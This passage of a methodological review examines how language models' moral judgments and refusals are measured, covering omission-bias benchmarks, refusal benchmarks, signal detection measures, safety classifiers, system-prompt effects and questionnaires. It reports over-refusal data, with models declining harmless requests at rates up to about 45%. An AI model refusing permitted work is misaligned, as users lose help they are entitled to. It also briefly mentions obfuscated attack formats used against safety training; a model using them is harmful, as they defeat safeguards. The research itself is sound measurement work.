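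Position effects also differ between models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CogBias* that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B chose the first option in opinion questions 77–79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

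One remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, two classifying models both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 such answers. The decisions also agreed well with ratings the models gave on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). This method would be useful for measuring omission bias, but the experiment scored answers by whether they followed costs and benefits or a moral rule, so it does not estimate the preference for inaction.

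### OMIT

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of scenarios. Each pair keeps the same two outcomes but reverses which one happens if the respondent does nothing. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. In the action version, the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the omission version, the friend is about to do it, and the question is "Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer?"

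A respondent that wants to end the deer's suffering answers "yes" and then "no", while one that opposes killing it answers "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the respondent has chosen inaction both times although the outcomes are opposite. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

The scenarios come from MoralChoice, a collection of moral dilemmas. GPT-5 rewrote the collection's ambiguous dilemmas as pairs, 657 of which were usable. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair five times, reasoning as a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, an Aristotelian virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. Lee and colleagues kept a pair only if at least one persona consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

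The main experiment covered eight models, and an appendix covered five more. The table shows ten of the thirteen. The last column equals 50% plus half the difference between the first two columns.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent outcome | Overall share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | 71% |
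| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | 49% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | 42% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that omission bias is present in every model and weaker in the larger model of each family they compared. But any inconsistent respondent can be expected to answer "no" to both questions some of the time. A respondent answering at random would do so a quarter of the time, and would answer "yes" to both equally often. Grok 4.3, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash answered "yes" to both more often than "no" to both, so they show no overall preference for inaction.

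The more serious problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so a bias toward inaction and a bias toward the word "no" produce identical answers throughout OMIT. To separate them, each version would need a second question in which "no" means action, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the omission version. Lee and colleagues say they follow Cheung and colleagues' definition, but they left out the rewording that the earlier study used to detect the yes–no bias.

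GPT-4o's results fit the suspicion that the two biases are mixed. It was the exception to the "no" tendency in the preprint and has the lowest rate of double "no" answers in OMIT. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are evidence against it. If the strong tendency to answer "no" found in the approve–oppose questions also applied in OMIT, the model would have answered "no" to both versions of most scenarios, but it did so in only 17.9%. The strength of a word bias evidently depends on the question and the dilemma, so researchers cannot simply apply a correction from one experiment to another.

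The two versions of a scenario may also differ in morally relevant ways. In the omission version, someone has already prepared to act, which can suggest that the action is reasonable. Lee et al. excluded bosses and other superiors from this role because a model might defer to them, but they allowed colleagues, courts and hospital ethics committees. A model that declines to start a procedure and also declines to overrule a committee that has scheduled it is not necessarily inconsistent.

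### Attempts to reduce the bias

Lee and colleagues compared direct answers with four other prompts. The averages are for the eight models in the main experiment.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
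| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Thinking step by step cut the rate of double "no" answers by 16 points. About half of the reduction went to consistent answers and the other half to double "yes" answers. Stating a principle first produced a similar split, but it raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of double "no" answers from 49.1% to 89.6%.

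Lee and colleagues suggest that models do better when they form a moral view before committing to "yes" or "no". Both prompts that asked for a tentative answer first made results worse, which supports this. Their analysis of the step-by-step reasoning supports it less. Language about moral principles appeared in 60.7% of the cases that changed from a double "no" to a consistent outcome, but also in 61.6% of those that changed to a double "yes". Invoking principles was thus associated with changing an answer, whether or not the change made the model more consistent.

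### OMIT's criticisms of the 2025 study

Lee and colleagues criticise Cheung and colleagues for using only 13 pairs of dilemmas, all about conflicts between utilitarian and deontological reasoning. That number matches the moral dilemmas in Study 1, but Lee and colleagues overlook the everyday dilemmas in Study 3, such as choosing between time with a partner and time with friends. OMIT also differs less from Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas than it seems to, since 166 of its 218 scenarios (76%) involve a conflict between the utilitarian and deontological personas, often alongside other conflicts.

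The OMIT paper fairly criticises the earlier study for covering few models and testing no remedies. It also criticises the study for having no reproducible method for selecting dilemmas likely to reveal the bias. OMIT has such a method, but the method affects the result. The average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% in the selected dilemmas, 17% in a random sample of all the usable ones and 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. Because the method selects for contentious dilemmas, the 30% rate doesn't describe moral questions in general.

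Lee and colleagues treat the higher rate in contentious scenarios as evidence that OMIT measures omission bias, but a bias toward the word "no" would probably produce the same pattern. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, the form of the question had the most influence when a model was nearly undecided and almost none when it clearly favoured one option. OMIT has no human participants, so only the 2025 study supports the claim that the bias is stronger in models than in people.

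### Whether the experiments isolate reluctance to act

Cheung and colleagues still provide the best evidence for a preference for inaction, because they varied the wording of the questions and found an omission bias as well as a yes–no bias. They also found that models avoided actions that broke no moral rule, which makes a preference for prohibitions a less likely explanation. OMIT adds scenarios and newer models, but it cannot confirm the result because it does not reword the questions.

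A model can tend to choose inaction in moral dilemmas without being generally reluctant to act. Its answers might reflect the moral view that people are more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, which gives no reason to avoid harmless actions. They might also reflect a preference for whatever is already under way, even if the model's own earlier decision started it. In one OMIT scenario, the respondent schedules a bank transfer and then decides whether to cancel it, and letting the transfer go through counts as inaction.

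Baron and Goodwin proposed comparing moral with non-moral choices, which would help to separate these explanations, but none of these experiments did so. The models in CORDA readily pulled the lever, which also counts against a strong, general reluctance to act. Cheung and colleagues' results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that several models from around 2024 favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more than people did, and that a tendency to answer "no" does not fully explain why.

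## Refusal benchmarks and signal detection

A general reluctance to act could also affect whether a model helps users. To separate this reluctance from skill at recognising harmful requests, researchers need a set of harmful requests, a set of harmless ones, and a reliable way to count refusals.

### Counting refusals

The simplest way to count refusals is phrase matching, which searches replies for stock expressions. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, counted a reply as a refusal if it began with words such as "I'm sorry", "as an AI" or "I cannot". They note that a model may begin this way because it objects to the content, lacks context or has no personal opinions, but phrase matching counts all three as refusals.

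The alternative is to have another language model read the whole reply and classify it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on 7,664 requests from ten public benchmarks, sending each request once to each of six models. Two judging models from other companies classified every reply, and Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if both classified it as a refusal.

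Phrase matching overcounted GPT-5 mini's refusals and undercounted Claude Opus 5's. It gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% according to the judges, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, against 11.5% according to the judges, because Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally. As a result, GPT-5 mini appears to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as often according to the judges.

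Judges also make mistakes. When Jordan's judges agreed with each other, a human reader agreed with them on 91% of a sample weighted toward difficult cases. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges classified the response as a refusal, while the human considered it an answer.

Results also depend on how a study defines refusal. If a user asks for a fake review and the model offers marketing tips, Jordan counts this as a refusal because the model has substituted a different task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) also counts replies that complete the task but add unrequested moral advice. Refusal rates from studies with different definitions are therefore not comparable.

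A single reply may also misrepresent how a model usually responds. When a model refused a request from outside the harmful sets, Jordan sent that request four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these requests drew at least one refusal and at least one answer. These percentages exclude replies on which the judges disagreed, which are often borderline. A more permissive rule raises the range to 22–35%.

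### Harmful requests alone reward refusing everything

A model that refuses every request will score 100% on a test of only harmful requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that something close to this happens in practice. They gave four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, first as ordinary text and then in an obfuscated format of the kind attackers use to get around safety training.

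In ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B declined 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In the obfuscated format, it declined 99% of both, while Qwen2.5-7B declined 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests in that format would rank Llama above Qwen, although Llama refused harmful and harmless requests at the same rate.

Such a test can also miss an improvement. Zhang and colleagues followed one model family through successive stages of post-training. Its refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% on obfuscated harmful requests and from about 79% to 48% on harmless ones. The model had become much better at distinguishing the two, but it would seem slightly less safe if judged only on the harmful requests.

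The size of these effects depends on the format. In a second obfuscated format, Llama declined 59% of harmful and 41% of harmless requests. The four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### Which benchmarks still distinguish models

Jordan's results show how much the choice of benchmark matters for newer models. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among his six models, counting only refusals that the models wrote themselves.

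| Benchmark | Kind of request | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe prompts) | Harmless | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 15.2% | 45.2% |
| JailbreakBench (benign half) | Harmless | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful half) | Harmful | 70.1% | 95.9% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 80.8% | 97.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 59.7% | 98.4% |

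XSTest contains safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Current models answer nearly all of them. Refusal rates in the table range from 0.4% to 2.8%, or from one to seven prompts out of 250, so XSTest can no longer rank these models reliably.

FalseReject, a newer benchmark, still shows differences between the models. Its higher refusal rates could mean that the models are overcautious with these requests, or that some of the requests are less clearly harmless than their labels imply.

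### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average than harmless ones, but the amounts overlap.

Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the rate on harmless ones. The function z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(95%) = 1.64. Discriminability and the criterion are then:

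- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily. At c = 0, it is as likely to refuse a harmless request as to answer a harmful one. This c is unrelated to the CNI model's C.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
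| A | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | +0.40 |

Model A looks safer on the harmful requests, and model B looks more helpful on the harmless ones. According to signal detection theory, they distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well, and lowering B's refusal threshold would give it the same refusal rates as A.

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the harm gap, which is H minus F. It is 75 points for both A and B, but it can change when only the threshold moves. If A's threshold fell until A refused 60% of harmless requests, A would refuse 99.7% of harmful ones. Its d′ would still be 2.49, but its harm gap would fall to 40 points. An advantage of the harm gap is that, unlike d′, it requires no assumption about how evidence of harm varies.

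Neither measure shows whether the model recognises harm internally, because a model might detect harm and answer anyway.

### Refusals from outside the model

A company's software can stop a request before the model answers it. Jordan distinguishes three layers of refusal:

- a classifier that stops a request before or during the model's reply
- a refusal written by the model
- a filter that removes a finished reply

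In Jordan's data, half of the Opus 5 refusals came from the first layer, a classifier, which stopped 794 requests while the model itself declined 790. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of requests and the model declined another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the refusals. A researcher who attributed all of these refusals to the model would greatly overestimate how often it over-refuses.

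Ignoring the classifier creates the opposite problem. The table applies the two formulas to Jordan's results on JailbreakBench, whose harmful and harmless requests cover matching topics. The classifier layer never stopped a request to GPT-5 mini or Haiku 4.5.

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, model's own refusals | 71.1% | 4.0% | 2.31 | 0.60 |
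| Opus 5, including the classifier | 89.7% | 8.0% | 2.67 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.8% | 9.0% | 2.73 | −0.03 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 95.9% | 9.0% | 3.08 | −0.20 |

Opus 5 appears far less ready to refuse than the other two models when only its own refusals are counted, but including the classifier removes most of that difference. With about 100 requests of each kind, the standard error of each d′ is between 0.25 and 0.3, so the differences in d′ could easily be due to chance.

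The first row treats requests that the classifier blocked as if the model had answered them. Leaving them out gives refusal rates of 87% and 4%, but the remaining requests may be less blatant than those the other models received. No calculation can show how Opus 5 would have responded to the blocked requests. Results from the classifier and the model should be counted separately in a study of the model, but together in a study of what users experience.

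### The effect of system prompts

Developers can use the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation, to change how often a model refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether these prompts help models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or only make them more or less likely to refuse overall.

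They wrote eight families of system prompts, each with a different priority:

- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- clarifying unclear requests
- relying on sufficient evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions
- ignoring instructions inside quoted or retrieved text
- offering safe help
- analysing or rewriting a text without obeying it

Each family had a vague version, an explicit version and an explicit version with a fallback for uncertain cases. One vague prompt in the refusal family was "Avoid helping with unsafe requests." Each version had three wordings, which made 72 system prompts in total.

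Ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest. Llama-3.1-8B classified the replies without access to the request or the system prompt. Its categories included compliance, refusal, clarification and safe help, and only refusals counted towards H and F.

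The table shows partial η², the share of variation a factor explains after excluding the variation due to the other factors.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Family of system prompt | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of system prompt | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered most for both measures. Among the prompt families, average c was lowest for the refusal prompts (0.30) and highest for the direct-answer prompts (0.55), and all 13 models had a lower c with the refusal prompts than with the direct-answer prompts. At the study's average d′ of about 2.4, switching from the direct-answer prompts to the refusal prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%.

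More detailed prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that system prompts mainly change the readiness to refuse. The evidence that prompts change c is strong, because c changed in such a consistent direction. The evidence that prompt families change c more than d′ is weaker than it looks in the table. Average d′ was 2.46 for the direct-answer prompts and 2.25 for the evidence prompts. That difference of 0.21 standard deviations is close to the largest difference in c, which was 0.25. But an effect of the same size has a smaller partial η² for d′, because d′ is the difference between two noisy quantities and c is half their sum, which makes the random error in d′ twice as large. However, the differences in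 d′ varied in direction between models, which supports their conclusion.

The clarity results show a sharper contrast between c and d′, but models may have refused more because the longer prompts mentioned refusal more often, rather than because those prompts were clearer. The vague direct-answer prompts don't mention refusal, while the versions with a fallback tell the model to refuse harmful requests. Several other families follow the same pattern.

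### Testing the assumptions

The study counts every reply other than a refusal as compliance, and this assumption affects all of its results. Suppose a model flatly refuses 50% of harmful requests, answers another 40% with a safe alternative and refuses 5% of harmless requests. If safe alternatives count as non-refusals, d′ is 1.64 and c is 0.82. If they count as refusals, d′ is 2.93 and c is 0.18. The first method penalises a model for handling harmful requests in a way that many developers want.

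The classifier also often mislabelled safe help. One person labelled 105 replies from the three commercial models, and the classifier matched that person's labels on 18 of the 21 refusals but only 5 of the 27 safe help replies. Most of the 22 errors on safe help don't affect d′ because the classifier gave those replies another non-refusal label, but it labelled six as refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not check the classifier's labels for the ten open models against human labels.

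The formulas also assume equal variance, which means that evidence of harm varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones. It might vary more among harmful requests, since they range from mild insults to serious crimes. Suppose the average harmful request gives 2.5 standard deviations more evidence of harm than the average harmless one, and the evidence varies 1.5 times as much among harmful requests. The table shows the effect of changing only the threshold.

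| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 20% | 1.95 |
| High | 72% | 5% | 2.21 |

d′ rises with the threshold even though the model has not become better at distinguishing requests. This could help explain why the direct-answer prompts had both the highest c and a relatively high d′. In this example, though, a difference of 0.25 in c would change d′ by only 0.10, about half the largest significant difference in the study. Unequal variance would also have lowered d′ as prompts became more detailed and c fell, but d′ did not fall.

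Gupta and Tanwisuth assume equal variance without testing it, but they could test it by plotting z(H) against z(F) for each model, with one point for each of the eight prompt families. If the prompts change only the threshold and the variances are equal, the points will fall on a line with a slope of 1. In the example above, the slope would be two thirds.

The analysis also assumes that a request is either harmful or harmless, with no degrees in between. Suppose a model refuses 99% of severe requests, 61% of mildly harmful ones and 5% of harmless ones. If half of the harmful set is severe, H is 80% and d′ is 2.49. If 80% of it is severe, H rises to 91% and d′ to 3.01, even though the model is the same.

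The choice of harmless requests can matter even more. In Jordan's data, Haiku 4.5 refused 97.8% of StrongREJECT requests. Combining that rate with its 1.6% refusal rate on XSTest gives d′ = 4.16 and c = 0.07, while combining it with its 45.2% rate on FalseReject gives d′ = 2.13 and c = −0.95. Both d′ and c therefore describe a model's responses to a particular set of requests rather than fixed properties of the model.

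In the system-prompt study, all the safe requests came from XSTest, but two thirds of the unsafe ones came from HarmBench. A model could therefore separate safe from unsafe requests partly by style or topic. JailbreakBench reduces this problem by matching its safe and unsafe requests by topic.

The results for the commercial models are especially uncertain because the 28 requests that all 13 models responded to include only 8 unsafe ones. If a model that always refused all eight instead always complied with one, its d′ would fall by about 1.3. That is more than the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro (4.08) and GPT-6 Astra (3.14), so the study does not establish which of them discriminates better. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted the whole analysis to these 28 requests, prompts still affected c more consistently than d′.

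### What companies report

AI companies publish safety results in system cards, which increasingly cover both policy-violating and benign requests. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 reported a "harmless response rate" of 98.76% on requests that violated its policies, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, and a separate refusal rate for benign requests. By February 2026, Anthropic had added harder sets of both kinds. A harmless response can be a safe partial answer instead of a refusal, so the harmless response rate is not the H in the formula for d′.

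For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports a high harmless response rate and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related requests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A lower c alone would produce this pattern, although d′ may have changed as well.

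OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A model's d′ rises if it refuses more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's claim doesn't establish that Astra refuses more harmful requests, because it is about safe completion, which includes replies other than refusals.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures cover only harmful requests. If Sol refused 2% of comparable harmless requests, a change in threshold alone could produce the same improvement, but Astra would then refuse 18% of the harmless requests. Without the refusal rates for harmless requests, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination.

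### Why d′ merges norms with consequences

Even a perfectly measured d′ cannot show why a model refuses, because norms and consequences usually favour the same response to a request. In the CNI model, with helping as the action, a typical harmful request corresponds to p2. A typical harmless request corresponds to p3, because an assistant has at least a weak duty to fulfil it. Refusal benchmarks leave out p1 and p4, the incongruent versions, in which norms and consequences favour different responses.

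The CNI equations show what this omission costs. Since H = 1 − p2 and F = 1 − p3,

H − F = p3 − p2 = C + N − CN.

Swapping the values of C and N does not change the result. The table shows the refusal rates of three invented models, all with I = 0.8. Each has the same rates on the congruent requests as model A above, so it has the same d′ of 2.49 and c of −0.40.

| Invented model | C | N | p1 refused | p2 refused | p3 refused | p4 refused |
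|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only consequences | 0.75 | 0 | 20% | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Considers only norms | 0 | 0.75 | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Considers both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45% | 95% | 20% | 70% |

These models differ only when a norm forbids something beneficial or requires something harmful, so ordinary harmful and harmless requests would not distinguish them, however many were used.

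Jordan showed that refusals depend partly on whether a request asks for usable content, such as instructions or scripts. He rewrote 265 requests for such content, all of which models had sometimes refused, as requests for explanations of the same topics. The models then answered 263 of them every time. But an explanation is both less useful for doing harm and less likely to break a norm against providing the means, so the results don't show how much each factor affects refusal.

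Im and colleagues asked nine models to rewrite hateful texts without the hate, a task in which helping reduces harm. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32% depending on the model and data set, and the refused texts were generally more toxic than average. A model that weighed consequences would have more reason to help with those texts, so refusals seem to depend partly on the wording of the input. But all the requests were legitimate and potentially useful, so the study cannot separate the effects of norms from those of consequences.

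A crossed design would vary the two independently. In the invented example below, the model is an assistant in a company's personnel office and can look up employees' records.

| Version | Norm | Benefits of helping | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Forbids helping | Exceed costs | An employee asks for a colleague's confidential home address, to return medication that she left at work and needs tonight. |
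| p2 | Forbids helping | Fall short of costs | The same, except that he wants to deliver an advertising leaflet. |
| p3 | Prescribes helping | Exceed costs | An employee asks for a copy of her own file, which the company has promised to provide on request. She needs it for a mortgage application. |
| p4 | Prescribes helping | Fall short of costs | The same, except that producing the file now would delay everyone's wages by a week. |

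As with the dilemmas, a model that follows only the norm would refuse p1 and p2, and one that follows only the consequences would refuse p2 and p4. With many such scenarios, a researcher could estimate C, N and I from the refusals and test whether the CNI model fits them. None of the refusal studies above, including Pattison and colleagues' work on unjust rules, crosses norms with consequences in this way.

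The design would have the weakness Baron and Goodwin identified in the human dilemmas, because people may not see the intended norms. For example, some may think that an urgent medical need overrides confidentiality in p1. A separate group should therefore first judge what the norm requires in each version.

The facts in a request are often only the user's claims, whereas the facts in a dilemma are true by stipulation. A model may ignore the story about the medication because it doubts the employee, and a researcher would then mistake distrust for insensitivity to consequences. Putting the important facts in the system prompt or the company's own records would make this mistake less likely.

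## Questionnaires and latent-trait models

A questionnaire asks the respondent to rate general statements, whereas dilemmas and requests test a model on individual cases. Psychologists use the total score to measure an underlying trait. Researchers have given language models many questionnaires written for people, including some about morality.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, published by Kahane and colleagues in 2018, measures two components of utilitarianism separately. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should promote everyone's welfare equally, even if this requires personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One of the five beneficence statements is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need if it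 could do a great deal of good. One of the four harm statements is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024, presenting each statement ten times in each of six formats. Some formats reversed the order of the options or the meaning of the numbers. The models reasoned in writing before answering. The table shows nine of the models.

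| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| 282 people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither the public's views nor any established moral theory. Their results support the claim about instrumental harm better than the claim about beneficence. Of the 11 models with a usable score for instrumental harm, nine scored significantly below people. High scores for beneficence came mainly from smaller or earlier models, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about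 the same as people or lower.

The significance tests treat 240 or 300 replies as independent, although the replies concern only four or five statements. Wu and Deng's confidence intervals had the same problem. Marraffini and colleagues also discarded five of the 30 scores because the answers varied too much, using a cutoff they chose by eye. But they checked their results on nine open models with 90 new statements, which GPT-4 drafted and three experts on utilitarianism reviewed. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the average moved by less than half a point, so the scores do not depend heavily on the original nine statements.

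Agreeing with any statement on the scale makes a respondent look more utilitarian. Reversing the options cancels a preference for high numbers or for the first option, but not a preference for agreeing. That preference alone cannot explain why a model accepts one kind of statement and rejects the other, but it could still raise or lower both scores and so distort comparisons between models.

The choice of statements matters too. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) uses only the first six, to match the number of scenarios in another test. This leaves out the scale's one statement about omissions, that failing to help someone is just as wrong as actively harming them.

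### Traits and response bias

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from such a preference. They gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 tests of attitudes to risk, some of which involved choosing between gambles. For comparison, they used existing data from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk.

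The personality questionnaire contains forward items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and reverse items, such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent that tends to agree with everything agrees with both. If θ is the trait, B the bias and m the midpoint of the scale, the expected averages are:

- forward items = θ + B
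- reverse items = (2m − θ) + B

Half the difference between the averages therefore gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, and subtracting the midpoint from half their sum gives the bias. Suppose a model averages 4.5 on the forward neuroticism items and 4.1 on the reverse items, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2, close to neutral, and its bias is 4.3 − 3 = 1.3. With only forward items, its score would have been 4.5, and it would have looked highly neurotic.

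The correlation ρ between respondents' forward and reverse averages is negative if they differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five personality traits, it was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents, which is 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models. Without the five models that gave the same number to every item, the share in models is still about 78–87%.

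The bias also makes unreliable tests look reliable. The models' answers were highly consistent on tests with few or no reverse items (Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.96), but consistency fell to about zero on balanced tests. Across 29 tests, the share of reverse items correlated at −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people. The choices between gambles were no better than the questionnaires, because some models favoured an option's label or position whatever the gamble. The Oxford scale has no reverse items, so a high alpha from models would be little evidence that the scale measures a moral attitude.

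Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. Commercial models were less biased, averaging 0.23 on the study's measure, compared with 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average of all the human answers. Some models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones, so a shared tendency to agree with users is an unlikely cause.

The percentages describe differences between models, so a position that all models share counts toward neither trait nor bias. The finding therefore casts more doubt on a ranking of models by instrumental harm than on the observation that most models reject instrumental harm. The bias is also fairly stable within each model, so it is a real property of the model, though not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure. Models differed little in the traits themselves, which raises the bias share, so a share of 90% does not mean that the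 bias is large.

Meyer and colleagues tested personality and risk, not moral judgment. They also modelled only a preference for one end of the scale or for one option, not a habit of choosing extreme or middle answers.

### Item response theory

An average score treats all items alike. Item response theory estimates the respondent's trait together with the properties of each item. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a given response is

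P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

In a mathematics test, θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty, defined as the ability at which a student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance rises as ability passes b.

For refusal, P is the probability that a model refuses a request, θ is the model's readiness to refuse, and b is the readiness at which a model refuses that request half the time. A blatantly harmful request has a low b, because even permissive models refuse it. The discrimination a measures how well the request separates models that refuse readily from those that don't. The table gives invented examples.

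| Request | a | b | Refused by a permissive model (θ = −1) | Refused by a cautious model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatantly harmful | 1.5 | −2 | 82% | 99% |
| Borderline | 1.5 | 0 | 18% | 82% |
| Harmless but alarming | 1.5 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Confusingly worded | 0.3 | 0 | 43% | 57% |

We learn the most about these two models from the borderline request and little from the confusing one, even though the models refuse the confusing one about half the time on average. An adaptive test uses such estimates to pick the most informative requests for each model, so it needs fewer of them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this method to safety benchmarks, where models already respond safely to many requests and the requests vary widely in discrimination.

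### The meaning of θ for refusal

The meaning of θ depends on how the researcher scores the responses. If every refusal counts as 1, θ measures how readily a model refuses, much like the criterion c with its sign reversed. If the desired response counts as 1, a model scores 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. A single θ then makes sense only if models that are good at one are also good at the other.

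Over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests do not seem to reflect a single latent trait. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.03 between them across 21 models. If models differed only in their threshold for refusing, the correlation would be strongly negative, because cautious models would over-refuse more and comply less. If they differed only in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, it would be positive, because poor discrimination increases both errors. A correlation near zero suggests that models differ in both respects, which would require at least two latent traits. With only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

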